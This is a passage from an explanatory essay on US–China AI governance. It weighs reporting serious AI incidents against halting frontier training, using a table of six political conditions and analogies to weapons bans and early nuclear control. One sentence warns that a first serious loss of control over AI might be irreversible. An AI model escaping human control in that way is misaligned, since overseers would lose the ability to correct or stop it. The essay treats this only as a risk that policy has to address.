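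The argument is strong against a long halt, which would delay medical and economic benefits whether or not the feared disaster was real. It is much weaker against warnings and safety tests, because they do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

Governments sometimes restrain a technology before it causes a disaster. They banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely, and Washington changed its policy this year because of what Mythos could do, before it had done much harm. Some people still expect no serious restraint on AI until it causes a disaster. Harrison considers such "warning shots" important, and josefely's scenario for a slowdown begins with one. But a disaster doesn't guarantee agreement. After Hiroshima, American officials proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the reactors that made bomb material. The nuclear study in BlueDot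 Impact's collection found that the idea won wide but fragile support, even from sceptics. The authority was never created.

A disaster would probably help most if campaigners and engineers already had a workable plan. Waiting for a disaster is also risky with AI, because the first serious loss of control might be irreversible.

### Incident reporting compared with a halt

The six conditions give very different results for two demands that scientists have made.

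| Condition | Report serious AI incidents | Halt frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| A harm people can see | The Hugging Face hack | Mostly a future danger |
| Agreement among experts | All four speakers at the Security Council in September wanted some form of it | No agreement that it is necessary |
| Verification | Weak, though victims may notice an attack | Inspections and chip counts that do not yet exist |
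| Tolerable cost | Embarrassment and some lost secrecy | Revenue, growth and perhaps the American lead |
| An ally inside government | Bessent, with Trump's approval | Some members of Congress want limits on the pace, but Trump opposes them |
| A narrow demand | Yes, but nobody has defined an incident | No, though it is easy to state |

Verification is weak for both demands, but it matters far more for a halt. A government that hides an incident avoids some embarrassment and leaves its rival no worse off than before the agreement, whereas one that secretly keeps training during a halt could gain a lead of months over a rival that complied. Promises that require little sacrifice can therefore survive with much less checking.

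A halt does better on simplicity. Paul Scharre, in an excerpt in BlueDot Impact's collection, argues that complete bans on a weapon tend to be more successful than complicated rules about its use. A simple limit gives rivals an obvious point to settle on. "No gas" was a clearer rule than "some gas", and "no training above this size" is likewise clearer than "tell us about serious incidents". Neither government's announcement of the channel, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes such a limit.

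The two governments accepted incident reporting in September and have never negotiated a halt, as one would predict from the table. This is a weak test, because the conditions were chosen after the result was known. Analysts who know the two governments also tend to ask for small steps. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" and presents it as modest and pragmatic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips and military uses makes even safety talks vulnerable to suspicion.

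But a warning channel does not slow AI development. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that efforts to control AI mainly needed more time, and reporting an accident after it happens does not provide that. Declaring large training runs in advance, which War on the Rocks examines, would fall between a warning channel and a slowdown, because companies could keep working while the rival got some notice. Each government would still have to let the other check its chips.
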